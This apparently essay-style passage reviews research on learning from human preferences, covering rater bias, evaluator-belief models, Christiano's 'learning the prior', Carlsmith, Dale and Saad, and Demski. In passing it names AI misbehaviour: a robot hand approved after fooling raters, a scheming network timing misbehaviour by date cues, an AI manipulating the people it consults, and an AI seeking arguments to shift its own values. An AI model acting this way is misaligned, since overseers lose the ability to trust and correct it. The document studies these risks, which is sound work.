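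The second assumption fails when raters' mistakes lean in one direction. If tired raters tend to pick the longer answer, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher. Shuffling the order of the answers doesn't correct this, though it does cancel out a habit of picking whichever comes first.

### A thousand comparisons from twenty raters

Suppose 20 raters each make 50 comparisons between a cautious answer and a blunt one, and they pick the cautious answer 60% of the time. If all 1,000 judgements were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about three percentage points, and an engineer could be confident that people like these raters generally prefer caution.

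But one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. Suppose the correlation between two judgements by the same rater is 0.2. Someone who picked the cautious answer once then has a 68% chance of picking it in another comparison, while someone who picked the blunt answer has a 48% chance. A standard formula for grouped data gives the number of independent judgements that the 1,000 are worth:

1,000 / (1 + (50 − 1) × 0.2) = 1,000 / 10.8 ≈ 93

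The margin grows to about ten points, so the true share could be from 50% to 70%. If the same 20 raters made twice as many comparisons, their 2,000 comparisons would be equivalent to only 96 independent ones, and adding more from these raters could never raise that number above 100. Spreading the original 1,000 comparisons over 200 raters would make them equivalent to about 556.

### How pooling hides a strong preference

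Hiring more raters does not help if all their answers go into one score. Suppose raters compare a plain answer with one that contains a joke. Nine in ten mildly like the joke and choose that answer 60% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.41 in its favour. The others find the joke demeaning and choose the answer containing it 1% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 4.6 against that answer.

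Together, the raters choose the joke 54% of the time, so a single reward model scores it 0.16 higher and the chatbot learns to tell it. But the individual gaps average about 0.09 against the joke. Even if the minority hated the joke so much that they never chose it, the pooled share would still be 54%.

Averaging the gaps is not obviously fairer, though, because it assumes that a gap of 4.6 means the same for everyone. The formula measures how consistently people choose, and a rater may be very consistent about something that hardly matters to them. Whether to count how many people prefer each option or add up how strongly they prefer it is a normative assumption. A developer who pools the ratings has more or less chosen to count people, perhaps without noticing.

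### A statistical case against learning from observed preferences

People who agree to rate answers may differ from those who refuse, and both may differ from the people who will use the system. Unrecorded factors may also influence the ratings. Collecting more ratings reduces random error, but not the errors these problems cause. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, argue that problems like these are a reason to avoid training on observed preferences wherever possible.

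Using chatbots may also change what people like in an answer, which is another case of performative prediction. Rodemann and colleagues add that a developer who makes no explicit assumption about how the raters relate to everyone else is in effect making the strongest possible assumption, that only the sample matters. Once a network has learned the resulting biases, they are hard to separate from everything else it has learned.

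They classify alignment methods in two ways. *Empirical* alignment takes its target from observed behaviour, while *prescriptive* alignment takes it from principles stated in advance. *Forward* alignment happens before release, and *backward* alignment happens during or after use. They oppose only forward empirical alignment, which includes standard reward models. They would accept forward training on stated principles, rules that constrain a finished model's output, and corrections made after inspecting how a finished model reaches its decisions.

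They argue for principles on the grounds that people are better at agreeing on them than at following them. Most people accept that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C, but people break this rule in many experiments. So in one procedure they recommend, when a rater has put A above B and B above C, the program fills in A above C and skips that question.

Skipping the comparison guarantees a consistent ranking but loses evidence. If the rater misread B, that comparison might have revealed the mistake. Requiring consistency also rules out very little, since ten answers can be ranked consistently in more than 3.6 million ways and the principle does not favour any of them.

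Rodemann and colleagues also present a case study comparing two methods of choosing each next word from the language model GPT-2 XL. The first method scored higher, 87 to 83, on an empirical measure of how closely the output resembles human writing. The second scored higher, 90 to 82, on a prescriptive measure that rewards coherent text without repetition. Human judges preferred the second method's text 66% of the time for coherence and 59% for fluency. This is an odd argument against relying on observed preferences, because the judges' choices are themselves observed preferences.

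They discuss two opposing views. Supporters of the usual approach can point to InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, which became more useful to a particular group of people after training on human feedback and cost less than larger models. Others might reject alignment to humans altogether when the goal is scientific discovery. AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go without studying human games and became stronger than an earlier version that had studied them.

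Rodemann and colleagues are most persuasive when they demand that developers state how their raters relate to the people the system will serve. Their line between the two kinds of alignment is less clear. They acknowledge that statisticians already have remedies for many of these biases, which work by adding assumptions about the population. They count those assumptions as prescriptive, so a carefully designed survey of preferences would be partly prescriptive too.

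### Modelling what the evaluator believes

The last of the four assumptions, that raters see what matters, failed in an early experiment. Researchers were training a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, and raters judged it from video. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the raters thought it had grasped the ball and approved.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose crediting the approval to what the evaluator believed had happened. They describe behaviour by its features, such as "the hand is at the ball" or "the hand has grasped the ball", and assume that the evaluator's values add up across features:

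true value of the behaviour = Σ λ(ω) × R(ω)

feedback = Σ ε(ω) × R(ω)

Here R(ω) is how much the evaluator values feature ω, λ(ω) is how strongly the feature is actually present, and ε(ω) is how strongly the evaluator believes it is present. Given ε, the AI can work out R from the feedback, then use R and λ to calculate the behaviour's true value.

Suppose an evaluator mistakes a video of the hand hovering in front of the ball for a grasp and gives it 10 (the scores here are invented). An AI designed to assume that the evaluator saw what happened would infer that hovering is worth 10, whereas one that accounts for the mistake would infer only that being at the ball and grasping it are worth 10 together. The evaluator then gives 1 to another video, filmed from the side, which shows the hand at the ball without a grasp. An AI that accounts for the mistake can now infer that being at the ball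 is worth 1 and grasping it is worth 9, so it should grasp the ball instead of hovering.

With only the first video, there would have been many ways to divide the 10 points. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears if weighted sums of the evaluator's beliefs can reproduce every combination of features that could occur. In the example, two videos that led the evaluator to different beliefs were enough to resolve the ambiguity for two features.

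To use the method, someone has to know in advance which features the evaluator thinks in terms of, how strongly each behaviour has them, and what the evaluator believes after each observation. In the main theory, the evaluator also gives exact scores, whereas real raters usually just choose between two options. The features' values must also be additive, so if a grasp is good only when it is gentle, "gentle grasp" has to be a feature of its own.

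Feedback alone cannot confirm the belief model either. A score of 10 for hovering could come from an evaluator who mistook it for a grasp, or from one who saw the gap and likes hovering. This is the same problem as with Omar's cake, with the evaluator's beliefs in place of Omar's weak will.

Lang and Forré admit that nobody has a full list of the features people use. They show that a broader belief model is enough if it can represent all the values and feedback that the true one allows, provided it has no remaining ambiguity. They tentatively suggest building such a model from a large pretrained network, which may already represent many of the concepts people think with. The belief model would then depend on what that network has learned about people, including anything it has learned wrongly.

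### A mistake that models share with people

Liu and colleagues found that language models overrate human rationality. They tested how models predict people's choices and infer preferences from them. For the predictions, they used 9,831 problems in which people had chosen between two gambles. The *expected value* of a gamble is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. A 50% chance of $10 has an expected value of $5, so someone who takes a certain $4 instead is not maximising expected value.

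When OpenAI's GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what a participant would choose, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rule "pick the higher expected value". People's choices correlated at only 0.48 with that rule, and at 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions. When asked to predict monkeys' choices, GPT-4o gave less rational answers, which were closer to what the people had chosen.

The format of the task may explain part of the gap. In trial runs, models that reasoned step by step gave the same answer every time. Each prediction was therefore all or nothing, like the rule, while the people were often divided. But the pattern was similar, with somewhat lower correlations, when the researchers asked the models what share of people would choose each gamble.

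To test how language models infer preferences, Liu and colleagues used 47 choices between groups of sweets, all involving the same target sweet. A person who gives up two other sweets for the target seems to like it more than a person who gives up one. GPT-4o ranked the choices by how strongly each suggested a liking for the target, and its ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking. People's ranking correlated at 0.98 with that of a model that assumes choosers are rational. When the items were electric shocks, GPT-4o's correlation with people was 0.87.

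The two tests suggest that the models have learned how people think others decide, rather than how people do decide. Liu and colleagues say this may come partly from the training text, since editors remove faulty reasoning from books and articles. Human ratings could reinforce it if raters reward the behaviour they expect. The researchers did not test either explanation or ask people to predict others' choices in the gambles, although they cite earlier work in which people expected others to be closer to neutral about risk than they were themselves.

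Raters would have trouble correcting this mistake because they make it too. A simulated person who always reasons well may seem realistic to them, and more of their ratings would only repeat the error. Records of what people actually chose can reveal it.

### Do newer models make the same mistake?

GPT-4o came out in 2024, and many later studies measure what models choose for themselves rather than what they predict people will choose. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, make very rational choices for themselves. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) found that the choices of GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with maximising the expected payoff, compared with 0.14 for 360 people. The study used only three basic pairs of gambles, and Ge and colleagues think the figure for people is so low because those pairs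 bring out human departures from the rule. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 took a gamble 99% of the time when the gamble had a higher expected value than the sure option, and 3% of the time when it had a lower one.

A model that chooses rationally could still predict that people will not. Strategic games give some evidence on whether models do this. In one game, each player guesses a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average guess. If all players reason perfectly and expect the others to do the same, they all guess 0. Real players guess much higher, so to win, a player has to judge how far the others will reason.

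Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, had five language models play against descriptions of the people in earlier experiments. They conclude that the models tend to see their opponents as more sophisticated than human players do, because the models usually guessed lower than the people had. But a player should guess below the average to win, so the winning number is the better test of how well a model judged its opponents. These are the average guesses for two games with students, with approximate winning numbers calculated from the students' averages:

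| Player | Target: half the average | Target: two-thirds of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 27.1 | 36.7 |
| *Winning number* | *13.5* | *24.5* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.7 | 16.2 |
| GPT-4o | 20.4 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.6 | 22.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.2 | 14.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.0 | 2.8 |

By this measure, Llama badly overestimated the students' sophistication, and Gemini overestimated it too. Claude's guess was nearly right in the first game and too low in the second. GPT-4o guessed too high in the first game, as if it had underestimated the students. The prompt also told the models that they had the same skills and intelligence as their opponents, so a low guess could reflect a failure to play the part of a student rather than a misjudgement of students.

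Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, ran the two-thirds game with 28 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In 21 of them, guesses were clearly higher against humans (median 20) than against other AIs (median 0). Kim interprets the difference as self-awareness, but a prediction that AIs play closer to the theory would be enough to explain it. A guess of 20 is right if people average 30. That is slightly too low for the students in the table, but almost exactly right for a group of economics students who averaged 29.3, as reported by Alekseenko and colleagues. Most of these models predict that people will reason imperfectly, at least in a game that researchers have written about for decades.

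The evidence that models understate how much people *differ* is stronger. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann et al., 2025) asked 45 models to predict how groups of people had answered questions from 20 data sets, including the collection of gambles that Liu's team used. A score of 0 meant predicting no better than giving every option equal probability, and 100 meant a perfect match. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and letting it reason for longer did not help. Training models to follow instructions improved their predictions on questions where people mostly agreed, but worsened them where people were divided.

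More recent models have the same weakness. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared eight language models with people in three economic settings. In one, applicants to a call centre chose between a standard office job and a more flexible one at various wages. As the wage gap changed, people moved gradually from one job to the other, while the language models switched abruptly. When the models answered a survey about household spending in the role of 1,000 different people, most matched the real spread of answers less well than an even split would have.

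Saxena and colleagues got closer to the spread of human answers with *decision models*, a newer type of AI that assigns a probability to each option without writing text. The best of these matched the spread of survey answers better than every language model, but language models were better at giving the most typical human response in economic games.

A model that matches human choices may not weigh price and quality as people do. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models choose between standard and premium products. Describing a purchase as a treat instead of a practical necessity made every model more likely to pick the premium product, as it does with people. According to one theory of human choice, this happens because people in the mood for a treat care more about quality and less about price. In the ten models whose weights could be measured,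 only 26% of the combinations of model and description showed both changes. An AI with the wrong weights could predict today's purchases correctly but mispredict them when prices change.

Training on human data can correct some of these errors. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) notes that differences between models and people in classic games have persisted across model generations and prompt styles. It also cites work in which training on the results of past social-science experiments brought a model's answers 36% closer to the spread of human responses. A model trained this way may learn how many people will take a guaranteed $4 over an even chance of $10, but deciding whether their caution is a mistake still requires a normative assumption.

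## Ways to choose the assumptions an AI starts with

Even a model that learns from records of people's choices starts from assumptions its designer must choose. The main proposals differ in what the designer supplies, what the AI may later revise, and how they can fail.

| Approach | The designer supplies | The AI may revise | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on human assumptions | People's judgements of what is plausible | Which explanation fits those judgements and the data best | People misjudge, or the AI imitates them badly |
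| Keep every standard open to correction | A starting standard and ways to correct it | Its goals and its methods of learning | Every correction needs a further standard |
| Compare several assumptions | A list of assumptions and a rule for when to ask people | How much weight each assumption gets | Every assumption on the list shares a mistake |

### Learning a prior from people

Christiano regards a poor prior as a safety problem and looked for a way to give a network a human prior. *Learning the prior* (2020) begins with an easy case, in which someone has a record of past forecasting questions with their answers and wants to predict the answers to new ones. If the record is short, a person can read all of it and then make the predictions. If there are too many new questions for people to answer, they can answer a random sample and a network can learn to imitate them on the rest. The network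 then handles only questions from the same source as its training sample, so people make the inference from past to future.

When the record is too long for anyone to read, Christiano adds a background text, Z, which might contain a few models, assumptions and estimates.

1. People judge how plausible Z is before looking at the record, which gives Prior(Z).
2. People take Z as true and say how probable each answer y is for one past case x. A network, f, learns to imitate them, since nobody could do this for billions of cases.
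3. A search looks for the text with the highest score, adding up the second term over all past cases:

log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y|x, Z)

4. People use the winning text to answer a random sample of the new questions, and a network learns to imitate those answers on the rest.

The first term measures plausibility and the second measures fit. The selected text is roughly the one people would find most probable if they could read the whole record, but each person only has to consider one case at a time.

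*Notes on Learning the Prior*, a detailed review of the scheme, describes an example by Beth Barnes, who developed a simplified version. Every husky in a set of training photos stands on snow, but some huskies in the new photos are on grass. A network could learn that white pixels in the lower half of a picture mean "husky". People who have never heard of huskies would find that rule absurd and prefer one about large, fluffy, wolf-like dogs.

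Suppose, with invented figures, that people give the wolf text a prior of one in a thousand and the snow text one in a million. If people using either text give the right label a 90% probability on each of 100 husky photos, both texts fit the photos equally well, so the priors alone make the wolf text 1,000 times as probable as the snow text. People who use the wolf text will recognise a husky on grass.

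But snow is easier to spot than a resemblance to wolves. If people using the snow text can assign the right label a probability of 99% instead of 90%, the result changes. These scores use natural logarithms and assume that the texts do equally well on other breeds.

| Text | Log of prior | Fit to 100 husky photos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies look like wolves | −6.9 | −10.5 | −17.4 |
| Dogs on snow are huskies | −13.8 | −1.0 | −14.8 |
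| Huskies look like wolves, and all those in this collection are on snow | −9.2 | −1.0 | −10.2 |

The snow text overtakes the wolf text at the 73rd husky photo, because the fit counts for more with every photo while the prior stays fixed. A human prior therefore protects against a foolish rule only if the rule has little or no advantage in fit. The third text, with a prior of one in ten thousand, beats both. The search has to find this text before anyone can read it and learn not to expect snow in the new photos.

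### Objections to learning the prior

One obstacle is that searching through texts is much harder than training a network, because small changes in wording don't lead smoothly to a better score. Some knowledge is also hard to put into words. For example, people learn to recognize dog breeds better from pictures than from descriptions. If the scheme performs worse than an ordinary network, developers will probably use the network.

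Christiano suggested that Z could be as large as a library. Two AI systems might debate what it implies about a particular case, and a person would judge using only the relevant passages they cite. About a year later, he had moved away from this idea and expected Z to reflect the structure of the ordinary network. According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Geoffrey Irving also thinks Z will probably be a network's weights.

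People would then need labels that explain what each part of the network does. If they saw that the "snow detector" could activate the "husky detector" even without ears or fur in the image, they could give that network a low prior. But researchers would first have to label networks accurately and completely. If they could do that, they might be able to find out what a network has learned by inspecting it directly, without this scheme.

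People may also judge plausibility badly. One commenter observes that people struggle to assign priors even to simple statements, and that this is the main reason they need science. The reply is that we have nothing better than people's best judgement with AI help, and that people who trust a network's prior more than their own can adopt it. This is fair, but the judgements can still be inaccurate. For example, people overrate one another's rationality, so they would give too high a prior to a text that made the same mistake. Records of real choices could correct this through the second term, at least for choices similar to those recorded.

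Long texts make the judgement even harder. If Z contains 1,000 independent statements and each is 99% likely, the chance that all of them are true is about 0.004%. Real statements depend on one another, and nobody can keep track of those dependencies across thousands of statements.

Judging statements in small groups does not solve this, as an example adapted from *Notes on Learning the Prior* shows. Suppose someone rolls a fair four-sided die, and a text states that it shows "1 or 4", "2 or 4" and "3 or 4". Each statement has a probability of 1/2, any two are both true with probability 1/4, and all three are true with probability 1/4. If the statements are instead "1 or 2", "1 or 3" and "2 or 3", the probabilities for single statements and pairs stay the same, but all three can never be true. Someone who had judged only single statements and pairs could not tell whether the whole text had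 a 25% chance of being true or no chance. Irving still hopes that small groups will be enough if researchers can learn when judging statements this way is misleading.

Another commenter worries that Z could contain patterns that mean nothing to people but carry information to the network. Christiano replies that f learns only to imitate what people say after reading Z, not to match the correct answers, so hidden patterns would not help. This holds if f imitates people accurately, but a search for the highest-scoring text will also tend to find texts for which f wrongly predicts that people would give good answers. Christiano plans to keep retraining f on the current text, which should help, though he accepts that image classifiers built this way would remain vulnerable to pictures designed to fool them.

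The last step also relies on a network to imitate people. Suppose people check 10,000 of its answers and it then gives 100,000 more. If each answer has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being a failure, the network has a 90% chance of passing every check and a 63% chance of failing at least once in use. Christiano agrees that the checks limit only the average error. He still counts the scheme as progress, because without it nobody could tell which answers were good. *Notes on Learning the Prior* adds that the new questions never come from exactly the same source as the checked ones, since time passes between them. A scheming network could use signs of the date to decide when to misbehave.

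Neither Christiano's post nor the review reports an experiment with the scheme. Barnes said on a podcast that the direction seemed right but nobody had in mind a version that seemed likely to work. Language models can now do much of the reading and judging that Christiano wanted people to do, so a trial should be far cheaper than it was in 2020. But a model that replaced people would bring in assumptions from its pretraining, and the scheme was supposed to keep such assumptions out.

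### Extending concepts as people would

A text about dog breeds does not show how to apply a word like "manipulation" to situations nobody has encountered. Carlsmith argues that philosophers already work on this kind of problem when they compare intuitions about particular cases with general principles and adjust each to fit the other. He wants AI systems to do this as people would, which he calls "human-like philosophy".

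He says "human-like" rather than "correct" because there may be no correct answer. Suppose an AI has to decide whether scientists may use pigs in medical experiments. Existing moral practice could develop in several directions, and perhaps none of them is objectively right. People may still want it to develop in their own way, even if they cannot describe that way. They also differ, so someone has to decide whose way the AI should follow.

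Carlsmith distinguishes the ability to reason like this from the disposition to do so. He expects advanced systems to know how people would extend their concepts, and worries more about whether the systems will extend them the same way. Training that disposition is hard because no experiment can show that an ethical conclusion was right. With forecasts, a developer can at least score an AI's short-term predictions to learn something about its long-term ones.

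He considers manipulation the most pressing case. People will rely on advanced AI for advice, including advice about how to make AI safe, and a system could influence them in ways they do not understand. It would need to recognise manipulation even in cases that its users cannot judge. It could consult people on many other difficult questions, but if it asked people it had already manipulated whether they had been manipulated, they might give the answer it had steered them towards.

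The likeness does not have to be exact, because an AI with a slightly inhuman idea of honesty could still be honest in every situation it meets. An AI also does not need subtle philosophy to see that killing everyone is wrong. Carlsmith would therefore start with systems for tasks that do not require a close likeness, then use those systems to work on the tasks that do.

This case for human-likeness is weaker for statistical assumptions. Carlsmith thinks that even alien species might converge on similar ways of predicting whether a new technology is safe, because there is a fact about what will happen. An AI that predicts the color of emeralds should likewise try to be accurate, whether or not people would make the same predictions. But no emerald observed before 2100 can give it a reason to prefer "green" to "grue", so it still has to get its starting assumption from somewhere else.

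### Should an AI distrust human assumptions?

Both proposals treat human judgement as worth passing on. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) examine arguments that human judgement about values is not. They illustrate the idea with an example. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by luck, but you no longer have a reason to hold it.

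An *evolutionary debunking argument* challenges moral beliefs on the grounds that natural selection favoured values that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not those values were correct. Some versions apply to all moral beliefs, and others only to particular ones, such as the belief that humans matter more than other animals. Dale and Saad do not assume that any version is sound, since even an unsound argument could change the values of an AI that accepted it.

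They see a dilemma for systems that learn by imitating people. If the people do not respond well to debunking arguments, the system will not learn to either. If developers look for better examples, they will find that experts disagree and that there are far too few examples to train on. Christiano's scheme has the same difficulty, because it takes Prior(Z) from people who may never have thought about where their sense of plausibility comes from.

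Keeping the arguments away from the AI would not work for long, because a capable system could reconstruct them. It might also take their absence from its training as a sign that they are good. Dale and Saad would rather have an AI that changes its values too little than too much. A wrong response to one philosophical argument could make a safe AI dangerous, while a correct response would not fix an AI that was already dangerous.

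The argument is weaker against statistical assumptions. An ancestor who expected poisonous berries to be nourishing next time would probably have left fewer descendants, so selection somewhat favoured accurate expectations about berries. The philosopher Sharon Street argues that we have no similar reason to think knowing moral truths helped anyone reproduce.

Even so, selection favors useful expectations, even if they are inaccurate. Suppose an animal uses one unit of energy by running from a rustle in the grass and loses 1,000 by staying when there is a predator. Running is then better on average whenever the chance of a predator is above one in a thousand. An animal that thinks half of all rustles are predators will do just as well as one that correctly puts the chance at one in a hundred, because both will run. Selection also acted on expectations only in ancestral surroundings, so it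 gives little reason to trust people's intuitions about proteins or financial markets.

Critics cited by Dale and Saad object that debunking arguments would also apply to many other beliefs. If they applied to all induction, they would undermine themselves, because they rely on inductive evidence for evolution. Using evolution to defend induction would be circular for the same reason. Debunking arguments are more useful as reasons to suspect particular human assumptions, which researchers can then test. The expectation that other people choose rationally failed such a test, but no such test could show whether humans matter more than pigs.

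An AI could apply the same reasoning to its own training and find that its designers chose an assumption for convenience. That would be a good reason to test the assumption. But if the AI dropped it, it would need another assumption in its place and some reason to trust that one more.

### Keeping every standard open to correction

If nobody can choose the right assumptions in advance, a designer could try to make all of them correctable. Abram Demski develops this idea in the series *Pointing at Normativity* and calls it "learning normativity", where normativity means roughly what people mean by "should". Language is one of Demski's examples. Nobody can write down all the rules of correct English, and correct usage is not simply what people say most often, because people make mistakes. Yet speakers can point out errors, disagree about a correction and improve the rules they teach.

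In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, Demski assumes that no goal a designer writes down and no piece of human feedback is perfect, so a system should be able to learn at every level. Suppose a chatbot learns from users' ratings which answers are good. It may also have to learn that tired users favour long answers, and so reinterpret ratings it has already received. Then it may have to learn better ways of detecting such habits.

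This could lead to an endless regress, since each standard needs a higher one to correct it and people can give only so much feedback. Demski proposes sharing lessons between levels, so that a mistake people correct at one level also counts against similar mistakes at others. One reader doubts that people can give good feedback about methods in general, because they often miss points that would be obvious in a particular case.

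Designers could instead add one component that evaluates all the others. Demski rejects this because nothing would then evaluate that component, which is just as likely to go wrong. Without such a component, the system would have to use each hypothesis to evaluate itself and the others, and it is unclear how the system should update on evidence when its trust in a hypothesis depends partly on that same hypothesis.

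A toy rule shows the difficulty of choosing starting assumptions. Suppose hypothesis A includes the claim that A deserves 80% of the system's trust, while hypothesis B includes the claim that A deserves 40% and B deserves 60%. The system averages these claims, weighting each by its current trust in that hypothesis. If it starts at fifty-fifty, its trust in A rises to 60%, then to 64%, and settles at about 67%. It would settle there from any starting point, so the designer's initial choice doesn't affect the result. But A comes out ahead without any evidence, only because its rating of itself is higher than B's rating of itself. If each hypothesis included the claim that it deserved all the trust, the system would stay wherever the designer had started it.

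One commenter on Demski's research proposes that the system treat its own program as a message from its designers. They chose the program because they expected it to lead to a good estimate of human values. If part of it clearly would not, the system could conclude that they had made a mistake. Demski likes the idea but objects that it commits the system to one model of how people communicate, which the system could never revise unless the model also applied to itself.

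Demski writes in *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* that "we can't avoid all assumptions", which seems right. The aim is to avoid those that go beyond what the designer meant, such as an exact numerical goal where the designer had only a rough direction in mind. But openness to correction is also risky because, as Dale and Saad point out, an AI whose values respond to arguments could seek out the arguments that lead to the values it would prefer to have.

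### Acting only where assumptions agree

Developers can also state several assumptions and check which conclusions hold under each one. Statisticians call this *sensitivity analysis*. Dale and Saad propose a version for values, an AI "parliament" whose members have different outlooks. The parliament acts only when most or all of its members agree. Its mistakes should therefore mostly be failures to act, which people can correct later by changing the members.

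One proposed test uses three copies of GPT-4. Developers would train one to reason like a utilitarian, one like a believer in strict moral duties and one like a defender of common sense. They would then give the copies invented evidence that people think early death is bad only because they evolved to think so. The copies would vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person is imaginary. The design passes if at least one copy votes no.

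The same method works for Lena, who chose a voucher worth 1 over a concert three months away about 65% of the time. Each discount rate in this table fits her choices equally well but implies a different value for the concert.

| Assumed monthly discount rate | Inferred value of the concert | Better gift if both are available tonight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.00 | Concert |
| 0.7 | 1.09 | Concert |
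| 0.8 | 0.73 | Voucher |
| 0.99 | 0.39 | Voucher |

If Lena faces the original choice again, the prediction in every row is that she will prefer the voucher, so the AI can go ahead. If both gifts are available tonight, the predictions differ between rows, so the AI should ask her. It can tell that the answer depends on the discount rate without knowing which rate is right.

However, agreement between assumptions doesn't prove that their answer is right. If the designer had listed only 0.8 and 0.99, both would have given the same wrong answer about tonight, because the concert is really worth 3 to her. Even when all four rows agree on the original choice, they share the normative assumption that the AI should go along with her impatience.

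The designer cannot fix this by listing every possible assumption. In the oatmeal example, the eight possible outcomes included both answers for every untried bowl, so a system that waited until all eight gave the same answer would never recommend anything. Someone has to leave most possibilities off the list, and that choice is an inductive assumption too.

Extra members also help less if they make the same mistakes. If three members each have a 10% chance of approving a harmful action, the chance that all three approve it is 0.1% if their mistakes are independent, but up to 10% if they aren't. Three copies of GPT-4 share their pretraining, so their errors probably overlap a lot. Dale and Saad also mention using different architectures and training data, which seems more promising.

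A parliament that acts only when all its members agree will also reject some good actions. If each member independently approves a good action 90% of the time, three members will all approve it 73% of the time, ten members 35% and fifty members about 0.5%. Dale and Saad accept that a large parliament that needs full agreement might hardly ever act. They also say that the approach is unsuited to combat and highway driving, where doing nothing can be as dangerous as doing the wrong thing. Training a single AI to predict the parliament's decisions could save computing power, but its designers would then depend on imitation again.

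Asking people helps only if they have information the system lacks. A person knows which gift she wants, but a doctor may have no more information about images from a new scanner than a diagnostic program has.

### Who bears the risk of error

How often a system should stop and ask depends on how harmful its mistakes are and whom they harm. Philosophers call the danger of drawing a wrong conclusion from incomplete evidence *inductive risk*. According to Ratti, Justin Biddle argues that developers take such risks at every stage, for example when they choose which kind of error to reduce, and that their values affect which risks they accept.

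Ratti discusses COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. The news organisation ProPublica found that it was more likely to wrongly label Black defendants high-risk and white defendants low-risk. The company that developed COMPAS replied that defendants with the same risk rating reoffended at similar rates whatever their race. Both claims can be true at once, as these invented figures for two groups of 1,000 defendants show.

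| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high-risk | 500 | 250 |
| Of these, reoffend | 300 (60%) | 150 (60%) |
| Rated low-risk | 500 | 750 |
| Of these, reoffend | 100 (20%) | 150 (20%) |
| Rated high-risk among those who do not reoffend | 200 of 600 (33%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |

The ratings mean the same thing in both groups, but a member of group A who would not reoffend is more than twice as likely to get the worse rating. Ratti notes that no such tool can score well on every measure of fairness. More data would not settle which measure to use, because the choice depends on how much errors about different people matter.

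Ratti goes further and questions the use of induction. The program judges a defendant by what similar people did in the past. A court could instead consider whether the defendant regrets the crime, whether poverty led to it, or what plans the defendant has. Ratti thinks treating a person's future as a repetition of the past erodes that person's freedom to shape it. On this view, improving the data or the measure is not enough, and anyone who wants to protect that freedom should not use machine learning for such decisions.

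A judge who decides whether someone's regret is sincere also relies on experience with other people, so the court would still be using induction if it set the program aside. But it can give more weight to evidence about this defendant and let the defendant answer it. This matters because, if the program is wrong, a defendant who would never have reoffended may stay in prison or a released defendant may harm someone, while the developer who chose the assumptions suffers neither harm.

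Ratti's argument does not cover how to divide these risks. The developer and the court chose to rely on the assumptions, so it seems reasonable to expect them to state those assumptions, test them on local cases, and pay for a human review whenever other plausible assumptions would change the decision. The defendant should not have to accept an untested prediction just because the review is too expensive.
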